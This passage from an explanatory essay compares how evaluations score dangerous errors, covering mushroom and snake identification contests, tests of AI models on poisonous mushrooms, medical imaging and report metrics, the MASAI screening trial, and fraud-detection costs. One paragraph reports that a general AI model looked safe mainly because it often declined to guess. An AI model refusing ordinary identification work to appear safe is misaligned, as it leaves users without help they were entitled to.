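Picek, Šulc and Matas give figures for all seven teams in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*. Their numbers differ from those in the table because the overview uses each team's best submission for each score separately. Ranking the teams on these figures gives a correlation of about +0.4. Most likely, weak models tend to be bad at everything, while among competent models the poison cost depends heavily on how cautious the developers chose to be. Jack-etheredge's results fit this explanation. The team's best poison cost in the overview was 0.082,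 half that of its submission in the table and almost equal to the overview's 0.081 for IES.

Macro-averaged F1, which gives every species equal weight, tracked danger better than species error did. The five teams' rankings on F1 and on poison cost had a correlation of +0.6. But the F1 scores ranged only from 51.4% to 54.9%, a spread too small to suggest that one team's poison cost was six times another's.

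The overview also lists an entry from a team called DS@GT with a poison cost of 1.604. Naming the same poisonous species for every photograph would give a poison cost of at most 1, so the entry did worse than an answer that ignored the photographs. DS@GT had technical trouble with its submission, and its later attempts beat the winning score. Still, a poison cost above 1 is a useful sign of a problem, and species error did not reveal this one, since the team's best species error was 0.391, about the same as upupup's.

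The contest provided less clear evidence of which team was best. The final ranking used about 4,500 of the 22,412 test observations, so each poisonous mushroom labeled edible added about 0.022 to a team's penalty. IES beat jack-etheredge by 0.006, so one more such error by IES would have reversed the result. Upupup's penalty of 0.072 means it made at most three such errors.

### How the winners moved poisonous species up the list

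Wolf and colleagues lowered their poison cost mainly with a step that they call poisonous reranking, which needs no retraining:

1. The network assigns a probability to each species.
2. The program finds the most probable species overall and the most probable poisonous species.
3. It divides the top probability by a fixed factor, such as 10.
4. If the poisonous species has a higher probability than the result, the program makes that species the answer.

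Suppose the network gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a grisette and a 7% chance of showing a death cap. With a factor of 10, the cut-off is 6%, so the answer becomes "death cap". If the chance of a death cap were 5%, the answer would remain "grisette".

They tried several factors on the contest's validation set:

| Factor | Species error | Poison cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.410 | 0.181 | 0.591 |
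| 2 | 0.411 | 0.144 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.106 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.492 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

The validation set had 45,021 observations, so these averages can be converted to rough counts. With a factor of 10, the model gave about 270 more wrong species names than without reranking, but its total poison penalty fell by about 4,700. Each additional poisonous mushroom it caught reduced the penalty by 100, so it must have caught at least 47 more. That is fewer than six extra naming errors for each additional poisonous mushroom caught, which is a very good trade under these penalties and would still be a good one if the penalty for missing a poisonous mushroom were 20 instead of 100.

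Raising the factor from 10 to 20 made every score worse. A higher factor can only change edible answers to poisonous ones, so it cannot create new misses, and the extra false alarms must have outnumbered the extra catches by more than 100 to 1. This is odd, because when the top edible species has a probability of 60%, a factor of 20 changes the answer only if a poisonous species has a probability above 3%. Penalties of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm would justify changing it at 1%. If the probabilities had been calibrated, the higher factor should usually have helped.

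The network's small probabilities were probably too high. Wolf and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which teaches a network to leave some probability on the wrong classes. Many validation photographs also showed species the network had never seen, so it had to spread its probability for those over species it knew. The team chose a factor of 13 by trying values on the public part of the test set.

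Reranking can also miss danger that is spread across several species, because it checks each poisonous species separately. Suppose a photograph has a 60% chance of showing a grisette, and each of ten poisonous species has a 4% chance. The total chance of poison is 40%, but no poisonous species reaches the 6% cut-off, so the answer stays "grisette". The expected-cost rule adds up the danger across species and would reject that answer. Wolf and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

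Other changes lowered the poison cost without reducing accuracy. When the team trained the network to recognise genus as well as species, the poison cost fell from 0.220 to 0.181, and species error fell slightly. They suggest this worked because most genera contain no poisonous species, so a model that gets the genus right seldom confuses poisonous species with non-poisonous ones. Adding the date, habitat, substrate and country of each find cut the poison cost from 0.068 to 0.051 and species error from 0.378 to 0.329.

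### Why "unknown" was an expensive answer

The contest's rules penalized caution about poisonous mushrooms by counting "unknown" as edible when calculating the poison cost. Answering "unknown" for a death cap added 100, the same as calling it a grisette, although a person who hears "unknown" is much less likely to eat the mushroom. Answering "unknown" for an edible mushroom added nothing to the poison cost.

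Wolf and colleagues built their system around this rule. It answers "unknown" when the entropy of its species probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, exceeds a limit. They set that limit at 2.5 when the leading species was edible and at 7 when it was poisonous. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the highest possible entropy for 1,604 species is about 7.4, so the system would almost never answer "unknown" when a poisonous species was in the lead. This was the right choice under the contest's penalties. In an app, it would mean confidently naming a poisonous species on very little evidence, though that errs on the side of safety.

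More worrying, the poison cost treated every species outside the training data as edible, according to Wolf and colleagues. A model could therefore give an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one without adding to its poison cost. In the 2024 test, 649 of the 1,398 species were absent from the training data. It isn't clear how many of them were poisonous, but a low poison cost isn't evidence that a model avoided dangerous mistakes on those that were.

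The organisers could have avoided both problems by giving "unknown" its own small penalty for every mushroom and labelling unfamiliar species by their actual toxicity. In 2023 they also used a score for biologists looking for new records, with a penalty of 10 for missing an unfamiliar species and only 0.1 for wrongly answering "unknown". They never combined those penalties with the poison penalty.

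### SnakeCLEF's milder penalties

SnakeCLEF used a narrower range of penalties. Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, list them as follows:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Venomous snake called harmless | 5 |
| Harmless snake called venomous | 2 |
| Venomous snake called a different venomous species | 2 |
| Harmless snake called a different harmless species | 1 |

Ignoring errors within each group, a model that minimises these penalties should name a venomous species only when the probability that the snake is venomous exceeds 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. It should therefore name a harmless species even when there is a one-in-four chance that the snake is venomous. The equivalent threshold for FungiCLEF is about 1%. Nothing about snakebites justifies such a relaxed standard, and the organisers didn't claim otherwise. They chose the penalties to illustrate that some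 errors are worse than others, and wrote that realistic penalties would depend on the venom, the patient, the antivenom and what happens after the identification.

They also simplified treatment by assuming that one antivenom works for every venomous bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person. There are actually hundreds of antivenoms, the right one may not be available, and unnecessary treatment can cause a fatal allergic reaction. The assumption makes it hard to interpret the penalty for confusing two venomous species, which is 2, the same as for a false alarm. That confusion would hardly affect treatment if one antivenom worked for everything, but in practice it could lead a doctor to give the wrong one, so the penalty looks too low.

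SnakeCLEF reported two results for each team. The total penalty adds up the costs above over the whole test, so lower is better. The weighted score is a percentage that combines macro-averaged F1 with measures of the four kinds of confusion, so higher is better. (The overviews for both years define the total penalty as Track 1 and the weighted score as Track 2, then swap the two names in the results.)

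The 2023 winner, word2vector, had a weighted score of 91.4% and a total penalty of 908. The runner-up, BBracke, scored 90.5% and had a better macro-averaged F1, but its total penalty was 1,409, or 55% higher. The whole gap in penalties came from India, where BBracke's penalty was 1,170 and word2vector's was 648. In Central America, BBracke's penalty was slightly lower, at 239 compared with 260. One team at the bottom of the table had a total penalty of 12,446 on 3,765 snakes. Naming the same venomous species every time would have resulted in a penalty of at most 7,530.

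Penalty totals can also hide danger when regions have different numbers of test cases. In *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024*, Picek, Hrúz and Durso report adding 462 observations from southern Africa, which they consider the most realistic part of the test because many came from people there who wanted a snake identified. They describe the region's penalties as relatively low and suggest that it may have fewer harmless snakes that resemble venomous ones. But the region also had far fewer test cases, and dividing the best team's penalties by the number of observations gives 0.77 per snake in southern Africa, 0.77 in India and 0.24 in Central America. By that measure, southern Africa was as hard as India, and its total was low because it had fewer observations.

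Several teams built the penalties into their loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Picek and colleagues conclude that this always helped and was apparently the leading factor in better results. For the runner-up, it improved macro-averaged F1 as well as the penalty-based scores. So including the penalties in training can make a model safer without making it less accurate, whereas reranking improved safety but slightly reduced accuracy. The conclusion rests on the teams' own comparisons, and only four teams submitted papers.

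### Who still scores the dangerous error?

The contests have since stopped giving dangerous errors an extra penalty. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek) reports that the 2025 contest turned to rare species with at most four training observations each and ranked teams by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right species is anywhere among the model's five guesses. A death cap therefore counts as correctly identified even if the model lists four edible mushrooms ahead of it. The winner reached 78.9%. The data included a toxicity label for each species, so the organisers could have calculated a penalty for mistaking poisonous species for edible ones, but the ranking did not use one.

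LifeCLEF, the series that included FungiCLEF and SnakeCLEF, has no fungus or snake contest in its 2026 programme. The programme's five challenges concern individual animals, sound recordings, marine images, plant pests in news articles and the plants in vegetation plots.

*FungiTastic* (2025), a public dataset by some of the same researchers, includes poison cost as an optional metric, with the same penalties of 100 and 1. The paper's baseline experiments focus on other tasks, such as recognising known species, detecting unknown ones and outlining the mushroom in the picture. The dataset has about 350,000 observations, which is plenty for developers to measure poison cost themselves.

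Tests of consumer apps mostly report how often the app names the right species. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Australia. The apps each identified between 30% and 44% of the poisonous mushrooms. These figures don't show how many of the remaining poisonous mushrooms the apps called edible.

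Studies of plant apps leave the same gap. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner* summarises a 2023 test of six apps on 38 species, in which even the best apps were wrong roughly one time in eight. The study, *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* (2023), cites an earlier test by Otter and colleagues on 17 toxic plants, in which one app identified eight and another only one.

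*Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms* (2026), a review of snakebite apps, describes a trial of Snake ID on 24 photographs, apparently all of venomous snakes. The app was right twice, found no snake in five photographs, named the wrong venomous species in seven and called the snake nonvenomous in ten. Under SnakeCLEF's penalties, the 17 wrong identifications would add up to 64 penalty points, even with nothing added for the five photographs in which the app found no snake. Naming one venomous species for all 24 would add up to at most 48. The sample is tiny, but a larger one is hardly necessary to reject an app that called ten out of 24 venomous snakes harmless.

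Even a good model can become less safe inside an app. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* points out that the apps reduce a ranked list of probabilities to a single name, without showing any doubt. A user who sees only "grisette" can't tell whether the death cap had a probability of 7% or close to zero, so they can't apply a cautious threshold if the developer hasn't already done so.

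For general AI models, the most relevant evidence is a September 2026 test by Quesma, which used photographs from FungiTastic and reported how often each model called poisonous mushrooms edible. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were the most accurate at naming species, but they still called around 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, did so for over a third. Muse Spark 1.2 looked safe mainly because it often declined to guess, which a contest like FungiCLEF would have counted as a miss whenever the mushroom was poisonous.

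The 12% isn't directly comparable with the 5.3% of FungiCLEF's 2023 winner. Quesma used about 20 photographs of each species, however rare, and gave the models one photograph at a time, while FungiCLEF's entrants could use several photographs of the same mushroom and details of where it grew. Quesma also put inedible species in a separate class, which makes the general models look better in this comparison. Its rate of edible answers for the death cap excludes a further 11% of answers that named an inedible species, mostly the false death cap. FungiCLEF would have applied a penalty of 100 to either kind of answer, unless its data listed the inedible species as poisonous.

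Quesma's follow-up, which let models answer freely and add warnings, also included a larger test with nine models and 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species. A model named an edible species without any warning only once, when Gemini 3.8 Flash called a brown roll-rim a shiitake. When its guess was wrong, GPT-6 Astra always asked for more evidence, such as a view of the underside, while Gemini 3.8 Flash asked 81% of the time. Yet GPT-6 Astra named the right species in only 32% of its free answers, compared with 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ranking the two by species accuracy would put Gemini well ahead, even though GPT-6 Astra was more careful when it was wrong.

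## How does medical imaging measure its most dangerous errors?

The organisers of FungiCLEF had to invent their own cost matrix. Researchers in medical imaging can consult a published guide to decide whether they need one. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is the work of 73 experts who spent two years agreeing on how to choose evaluation scores. A team that uses the guide first answers a fixed set of questions about its task, and a decision tree leads from the answers to recommended scores. Three of the questions concern dangerous errors:

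- Do some classes matter more than others? In a microscope image, for example, it may be more important to get tumour cells right than muscle cells.
- Are some confusions worse than others? In screening, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm.
- Does the team know what the confusions cost? A cost analysis might show that a miss is five times as costly as a false alarm.

Giving extra weight to a whole class has a different effect from giving it to a single confusion. Extra weight on melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, raises the penalty for every way of misclassifying it. That includes calling it a basal cell carcinoma, a slower-growing cancer that a doctor would usually remove anyway. A team can avoid this by putting a high penalty only on calling a melanoma a harmless mole.

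If confusions differ in severity and the team knows the costs, the decision tree leaves two options, expected cost and weighted kappa. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend expected cost by default. Kappa was designed to compare two raters when neither is assumed to be right, whereas a test compares a model with a reference answer. Kappa's chance baseline can also be weaker than always giving the same answer, as it was for the mushroom models. If the team doesn't know the costs, they recommend evaluating each class separately. In every case, they recommend also reporting scores for individual classes, because a single number can hide poor performance on one of them.

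One of the paper's examples shows how much normalised expected cost depends on the costs assigned to each kind of error. A screening system finds almost all of the rare positive cases, but about half of the cases it flags are false alarms. The paper presents this as a failure of the metric, because the system scores about 1, no better than answering without looking at the case. But it gets that score only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. If a miss cost five times as much, as in the paper's own example, the same system would score about 0.2.

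The guide doesn't say where the costs should come from, and clinicians had a small part in writing it. Only 7% of the experts had a purely clinical background, while 66% had a technical one. No more than 7% of the experts disagreed with any part of the final version, but their agreement is the main evidence in its favor. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no quantitative way to show that one set of scores is better than another.

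### Why the distance between grades isn't a measure of harm

Many diseases come in ordered grades, and contests often score grading with quadratically weighted kappa. Kaggle's 2015 contest on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is a well-known example. For prostate tissue that is either healthy or has cancer of Gleason grade 3, 4 or 5 (5 is the most severe), the squared penalties are:

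| True tissue | Called healthy | Called grade 3 | Called grade 4 | Called grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Grade 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Grade 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grade 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Classifying a grade 3 cancer as healthy has a penalty of 1, the same as classifying it as grade 4. Classifying a grade 5 cancer as grade 3 has a penalty of 4, although the patient would still learn that they have cancer.

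Suppose two models each grade 100 samples of every kind. Model C calls 20 grade 3 cancers healthy and makes no other mistakes. Model D misses no cancers but calls six grade 5 cancers grade 3. Their total penalties are 20 and 24, which give weighted kappas of 0.981 and 0.976, so Model C scores higher despite missing 20 cancers.

This ranking is right only if missing a grade 3 cancer is less than 30% as bad as understating a grade 5 cancer by two grades. It might be, since doctors monitor many low-grade prostate cancers without treating them, while a patient with an understated grade 5 cancer could lose important treatment time. But deciding this requires knowing how each answer would change treatment, which the number of steps on a scale doesn't measure. Maier-Hein and colleagues also mention that quadratic weights can lead to "paradoxical results".

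In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) separate errors that cross the line between benign and malignant from those that don't, regardless of distance. They trained a second model to spot likely line-crossing errors from the first model's probabilities. When the second model flags an answer, the system switches it to the most probable class on the other side of the line. This cut line-crossing errors by 12.6% on prostate tissue and by 34.1% on skin lesions, where the share of exact diagnoses also rose from 79.2% to 83.5%. However, these errors include benign cases called malignant, so we can't tell from the totals how many fewer cancers the system missed.

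### Fixing the sensitivity in advance

A team that can't put a price on a missed cancer can decide how many misses it will accept. It chooses a required sensitivity, sets the threshold to reach it, and compares models on specificity, the share of harmless cases that they correctly clear. Evaluators call this a fixed operating point. Here are two invented models tested on 100 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles:

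| Melanomas caught | False alarms, Model E | False alarms, Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 95 of 100 | 500 | 250 |

At 80% sensitivity, Model E is better, with a specificity of 95% against Model F's 90%. At 95% sensitivity, Model E's specificity falls to 50%, while Model F's is 75%. A clinic that insists on catching 95% of melanomas should choose Model F, even if Model E has the better average over all thresholds.

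Requiring a given sensitivity still means accepting some number of false alarms for each extra melanoma caught. Model E produces 450 more false alarms when it catches 95 melanomas instead of 80, or 30 for each extra melanoma, while Model F produces only ten for each. Anyone who thinks 20 unnecessary removals are too many for one melanoma should not require 95% sensitivity from Model E. The clinic should check this ratio before it chooses a round number like 95% as its target.

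Maier-Hein and colleagues stress that the threshold has to be chosen on separate data. Even then, a threshold that catches 95% of melanomas in one set of images may catch only 90% in the next, so a report should give both the target sensitivity and the sensitivity achieved.

Targets for an AI's sensitivity or specificity can also come from current practice. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, set one AI threshold to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and another to match their specificity. Those radiologists caught 63.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 97.8% of healthy women. Matching radiologists is easier to defend than an arbitrary target of 95%, but an AI with the same sensitivity could still miss more of the fast-growing cancers and catch more of those that pose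 little danger.

### Did skin-lesion contests measure missed melanomas?

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) has run contests in diagnosing skin lesions since 2016. It ranked entrants in the first contest by average precision, which summarises a system's precision across all levels of sensitivity (the share of melanomas it catches). *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection* (Møllersen, Zortea and colleagues, 2017) ranked the 25 entrants again by their specificity at high sensitivity. The winner fell to 11th place at 95% sensitivity and 15th at 98%. The entrant that came first at both levels had been 11th in the official ranking.

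Even the best entrant cleared only 39% of benign lesions at 95% sensitivity, so it would have sent most patients with harmless moles for unnecessary removals. The test set was also too small to rank the entrants reliably at very high sensitivity. It contained 75 melanomas, so 99% sensitivity meant missing only one. Møllersen and colleagues admit that rankings at that level can be "somewhat arbitrary", although they still favor high-sensitivity measures.

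For 2018 the organisers switched to balanced accuracy, another name for macro-averaged recall. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that the test set contained more melanomas than a clinic would see, and that earlier scores could depend on performance at uselessly low sensitivity. But melanoma was one of seven equally weighted classes, so missing a melanoma lowered the new score less than missing a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth that is much rarer in the data. Calling a melanoma a harmless mole also counted the same as calling it another cancer.

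The winner had a balanced accuracy of 0.885 and an AUC for melanoma of 0.949. The fourth-placed team had the best melanoma AUC of the top five, at 0.959, but a balanced accuracy of 0.856. A gap of 0.01 in AUC is small and doesn't show which system would have missed fewer melanomas in practice. Still, a hospital looking for a melanoma detector would have had reason to consider systems ranked below the winner.

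The same contest scored lesion outlines more strictly, giving zero to any outline whose overlap with the expert's fell below 65%. The winner failed this test more often than the runner-up (9.3% of images versus 7.9%) but still ranked first because the final score averaged failures with successes. Codella and colleagues note that averages often dilute such failures.

The 2024 contest came closer to measuring missed cancers. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025), a paper on one entry, describes the contest's main score as the part of the area under the ROC curve above 80% sensitivity. A perfect system scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. Performance at lower sensitivity doesn't count, so a system can't win by catching only the obvious cancers.

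This score still treats all cancers alike. According to *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, the final test set had 370,704 lesions, of which 342 were malignant. Most of these were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely kill. There were 99 melanomas, 55 of them confined to the top layer of the skin. A system that missed the other 44 melanomas and caught every other cancer would have a sensitivity of 87%, well within the range that counts towards the score. The organisers could have reported sensitivity for those 44 separately, though with so few cases the estimate would have been rough.

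### What a trial of 106,000 women left open

Contests use images with known answers, but a missed cancer in real screening may stay hidden for months or years. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome for MASAI, a Swedish trial.

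The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas. The trial tested a way of organising screening in which radiologists still read every mammogram.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
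| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (over 2 cm or more advanced) | 38 | 48 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not significant. The researchers had planned to test whether AI was at most 20% worse, a standard Gommers and colleagues call non-inferiority. The upper limit of 18% just meets it. Choosing 20% is a judgement about how many extra missed cancers would be acceptable in return for reducing radiologists' workload.

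Sensitivity clearly improved with AI, but interval cancers didn't clearly fall. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. So AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up between rounds. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have gone undetected until the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding these cancers raises sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. Sensitivity is therefore a poor substitute for the count of interval cancers, even in a randomised trial.

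The evidence is even weaker for the larger tumours. The 38 and 48 cases suggest a reduction of about a fifth, but a rough calculation gives a range from about half as many cases to a fifth more. Gommers and colleagues report these numbers only descriptively. Deaths from breast cancer would be rarer and take longer to count.

I'd expect most readers to assume that 106,000 women are enough to answer any question about safety.

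But only the roughly 175 interval cancers count towards this comparison. If the true reduction with AI is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on the most dangerous error, but it doesn't establish whether AI-supported reading is better.

An earlier analysis of the same trial was inconclusive even on whether AI helped find more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

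### Scoring the errors in a written report

AI systems also draft radiology reports, which have no fixed list of classes and so no ready-made confusion matrix. Evaluators instead compare each draft with a radiologist's report. A small change in wording can matter a great deal, as in *ReEvalMed*'s (2025) example of a report that describes an 8 cm tumour as 4 cm, but changing "severe" enlargement of the heart to "moderate-to-severe" would matter little. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) points out that a single score may penalise both kinds of error equally.

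Older scores for radiology reports track dangerous errors poorly. *RadEval* (2025) compared several scores with radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors. Across all the reports, BLEU and ROUGE, which measure shared wording, had no significant relationship with those counts. CheXbert, which compares lists of diagnoses, tended to give higher scores to reports with more of these errors. GREEN, which uses a language model to find and count the errors, was the most reliable.

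Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, go further and weight each finding on a chest X-ray by its severity:

| Finding | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that can stop the heart) | 1 |
| Changes treatment but isn't urgent, such as a lung nodule | 0.5 |
| Worth recording but needs no action, such as an extra rib | 0.25 |
| Expected or benign | 0 |

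The weights can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta gets no weight at age 75 but may count as a finding that changes treatment at age 25. The score is the total weight of the correctly reported findings minus the total weight of the invented ones, divided by the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report. Errors of detail, such as naming the wrong lung, also lower the score. A perfect report scores 1, and a report that calls an abnormal X-ray normal scores 0.

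Severity weights brought the error count closer to the judgement of six radiologists. Agreement rose from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80 across four sets of 50 reports, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of reports and 0 if they are unrelated. The score also ranked reports correctly in all 30 difficult cases, while no other score did so in more than ten. But Baharoon and colleagues designed those cases, partly to illustrate the principles behind their score.

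The weights also add only a mild penalty for errors that can be fatal. Suppose an X-ray shows a tension pneumothorax, a nodule and two findings that need no action, for a total weight of 2. A draft that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.5, the same as a draft that reports only the pneumothorax. Baharoon and colleagues write that missing a life-threatening abnormality "should dominate the evaluation", but giving it four times the weight of a finding that needs no action, such as an extra rib, doesn't guarantee this.

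*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses severity to decide which errors to count. The system splits both reports into single findings, matches them and sorts each error into one of four levels: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The main score is the number of errors above routine, including errors in statements that something is absent, which CRIMSON ignores. If a doctor ordered a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lung, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. But each counted error adds one to the total, so a critical error counts the same as a notable one, such as missing a small gallbladder polyp.

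On chest X-ray reports from the dataset that Baharoon and colleagues used, RadMatch's count of all errors had an agreement of 0.79 with radiologists' counts, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. On a new set of 300 CT reports, its agreement with radiologists on significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.40 between radiologists. Matching radiologists is less impressive here because they often disagreed about which errors were significant. They agreed much more on the total number of errors, at 0.69.

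In an audit of 60 studies, radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch counted, but they agreed with only 75% of its "significant" ratings and usually considered the other errors insignificant. Severity is therefore the least certain part of the score, and small differences between models in significant errors are not very reliable.

Corbière and colleagues also compared report-writing models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. Of 41 results for CT models, 38 were significantly worse than the template. One model, Merlin, reported that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 86% of the scans where the radiologist described a prostate. Chest X-ray models did better, and six of their 30 results beat the template.

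These comparisons count a missed finding and an invented one equally, which favors the template because it misses every abnormality but never invents one. If missed findings were weighted several times as heavily as invented ones, some of the CT models might score better than the template. Corbière and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, so a hospital could check this with its own weighting.

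## How does fraud detection charge each error by the money it loses?

A missed payment fraud costs about as much as the thief takes, so its seriousness has a more obvious measure than that of an error in a radiology report, which radiologists often disagree about. But one theft may be €20 and the next €20,000, so a single penalty for calling fraud genuine can't fit both. Turney uses fraud as an example of an error whose cost depends on the individual case, and points out that splitting a class into subclasses only partly solves the problem when the cost varies continuously.

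Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, use a cost matrix that contains the amount of the payment, A, and the cost of an alert, c:

| True class | Bank lets the payment through | Bank raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | A | c |
| Genuine | 0 | c |

An alert costs c even when it is right, because the bank still has to investigate and contact the cardholder.

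Charging the full amount for a missed fraud makes sense if the bank can't get the money back, which is usually the case with instant payments. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where transfers are final within seconds. In 2025, Pix's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims.

### A threshold that depends on the amount

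If a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent, letting it through has an expected cost of p × A, while an alert costs c. The bank should therefore raise an alert when

p × A > c, or equivalently p > c / A

This is the usual rule of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, but each payment has its own threshold. If an alert costs €10, the threshold is a 10% probability of fraud for a payment of €100 and 1% for a payment of €1,000. A payment of less than €10 is never worth an alert.

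A false alarm can also drive away a customer. If each false alarm adds a cost h, the threshold becomes (c + h) / (A + h). With h at €50, the threshold for a €1,000 payment rises from 1% to about 5.7%, so the bank needs a reasonable estimate of h as well as of the fraud losses.

Here are eight of the 1,000 payments a bank handles on an invented day. Two detectors use the same fraud probabilities. Detector G flags any payment with a probability above 20%, and Detector H flags any payment with an expected loss above €10. The other 992 payments are genuine, and neither detector flags them.

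| Amount | Probability of fraud | Expected loss | Truth | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 45% | €9.00 | Fraud | G |
| €15 | 40% | €6.00 | Genuine | G |
| €25 | 30% | €7.50 | Fraud | G |
| €30 | 25% | €7.50 | Fraud | G |
| €3,000 | 5% | €150.00 | Fraud | H |
| €2,000 | 3% | €60.00 | Genuine | H |
| €900 | 2% | €18.00 | Genuine | H |
| €100 | 1% | €1.00 | Genuine | Neither |

Detector G catches three of the four frauds and has an F1 score of 0.75, while Detector H catches one and has an F1 score of 0.29. But the bank loses more money with G. The fraud G misses costs €3,000 and its alerts cost €40, for a total of €3,040. The frauds H misses cost €75 and its alerts cost €30, for a total of €105.

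This comparison depends on a single €3,000 payment. If it had been genuine, G would have cost €40 and H would still have cost €105. The result of a test that measures money can therefore depend on a handful of large thefts, even if the test includes thousands of payments.

### Savings compared with a blanket policy

Researchers often convert the total cost into savings, which Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015), in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, define as

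savings = (cost of the cheaper blanket policy − cost of the detector) / cost of the cheaper blanket policy

In the example, the two blanket policies are flagging all 1,000 payments, which would cost €10,000, and flagging none, which would cost €3,075. Flagging none is the baseline because it costs less. Savings equal 1 minus the normalised expected cost, except that the cost of an error now varies by payment. Detector G has savings of about 1% and Detector H about 97%.

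Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested many detectors on 236,735 card payments from 2012 and 2013, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. These five show how far savings and F1 can diverge:

| Detector | F1 | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained with extra copies of costly examples | 0.450 | 31.7% |
| Random forest | 0.206 | 33.4% |
| Random forest that picks the answer with the lowest expected cost | 0.205 | 64.1% |
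| Random forest trained on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments | 0.036 | 56.8% |
| Group of decision trees built to minimise cost | 0.278 | 73.5% |

The decision tree had the best F1 score, but more than half of the detectors saved more money. Picking the answer with the lowest expected cost nearly doubled the random forest's savings but barely changed its F1 score, so a team that tracked only F1 would have missed the improvement.

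F1 was still of some use. Across five datasets, which covered fraud, loans, marketing and customers who leave, the same two methods ranked best overall on both measures, and the correlation between the two overall rankings was 0.65.

Höppner and colleagues found a sharper conflict in 31,763 transfers from a large bank, where the method with the highest savings had the worst F1 score. On a public dataset of card payments, however, their cost-based methods beat the ordinary versions on both F1 and savings. Whether the two measures conflict probably depends on how the amounts are distributed and how well the probabilities separate large frauds from large genuine payments.

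### Why a higher AUC can go with larger losses

Payment systems have changed a lot since those datasets, but banks rarely publish transaction records. Zeimarani and colleagues therefore built a simulator of Pix and adjusted it to match the central bank's published statistics. They compared fraud detectors with access to different information, all under a rule that sends suspicious transfers to analysts and blocks the most suspicious ones outright:

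| Information available to the detector | AUC | Share of stolen value flagged in time | Share of stolen value finally lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.941 | 88% | 12.2% |
| Everything except the amount | 0.994 | 66% | 14.9% |
| Everything except the receiving account's payment history | 0.992 | 43% | 14.1% |

The detector with the lowest AUC lost the least money. AUC measures how frauds rank against all genuine payments, but analysts only see the top of the list. A fraud that ranks above 99% of a million genuine payments still has 10,000 genuine payments ahead of it. In the simulation, only about six payments in 100,000 were fraudulent, so a detector could have a nearly perfect AUC and still rank most frauds too low for analysts to see.

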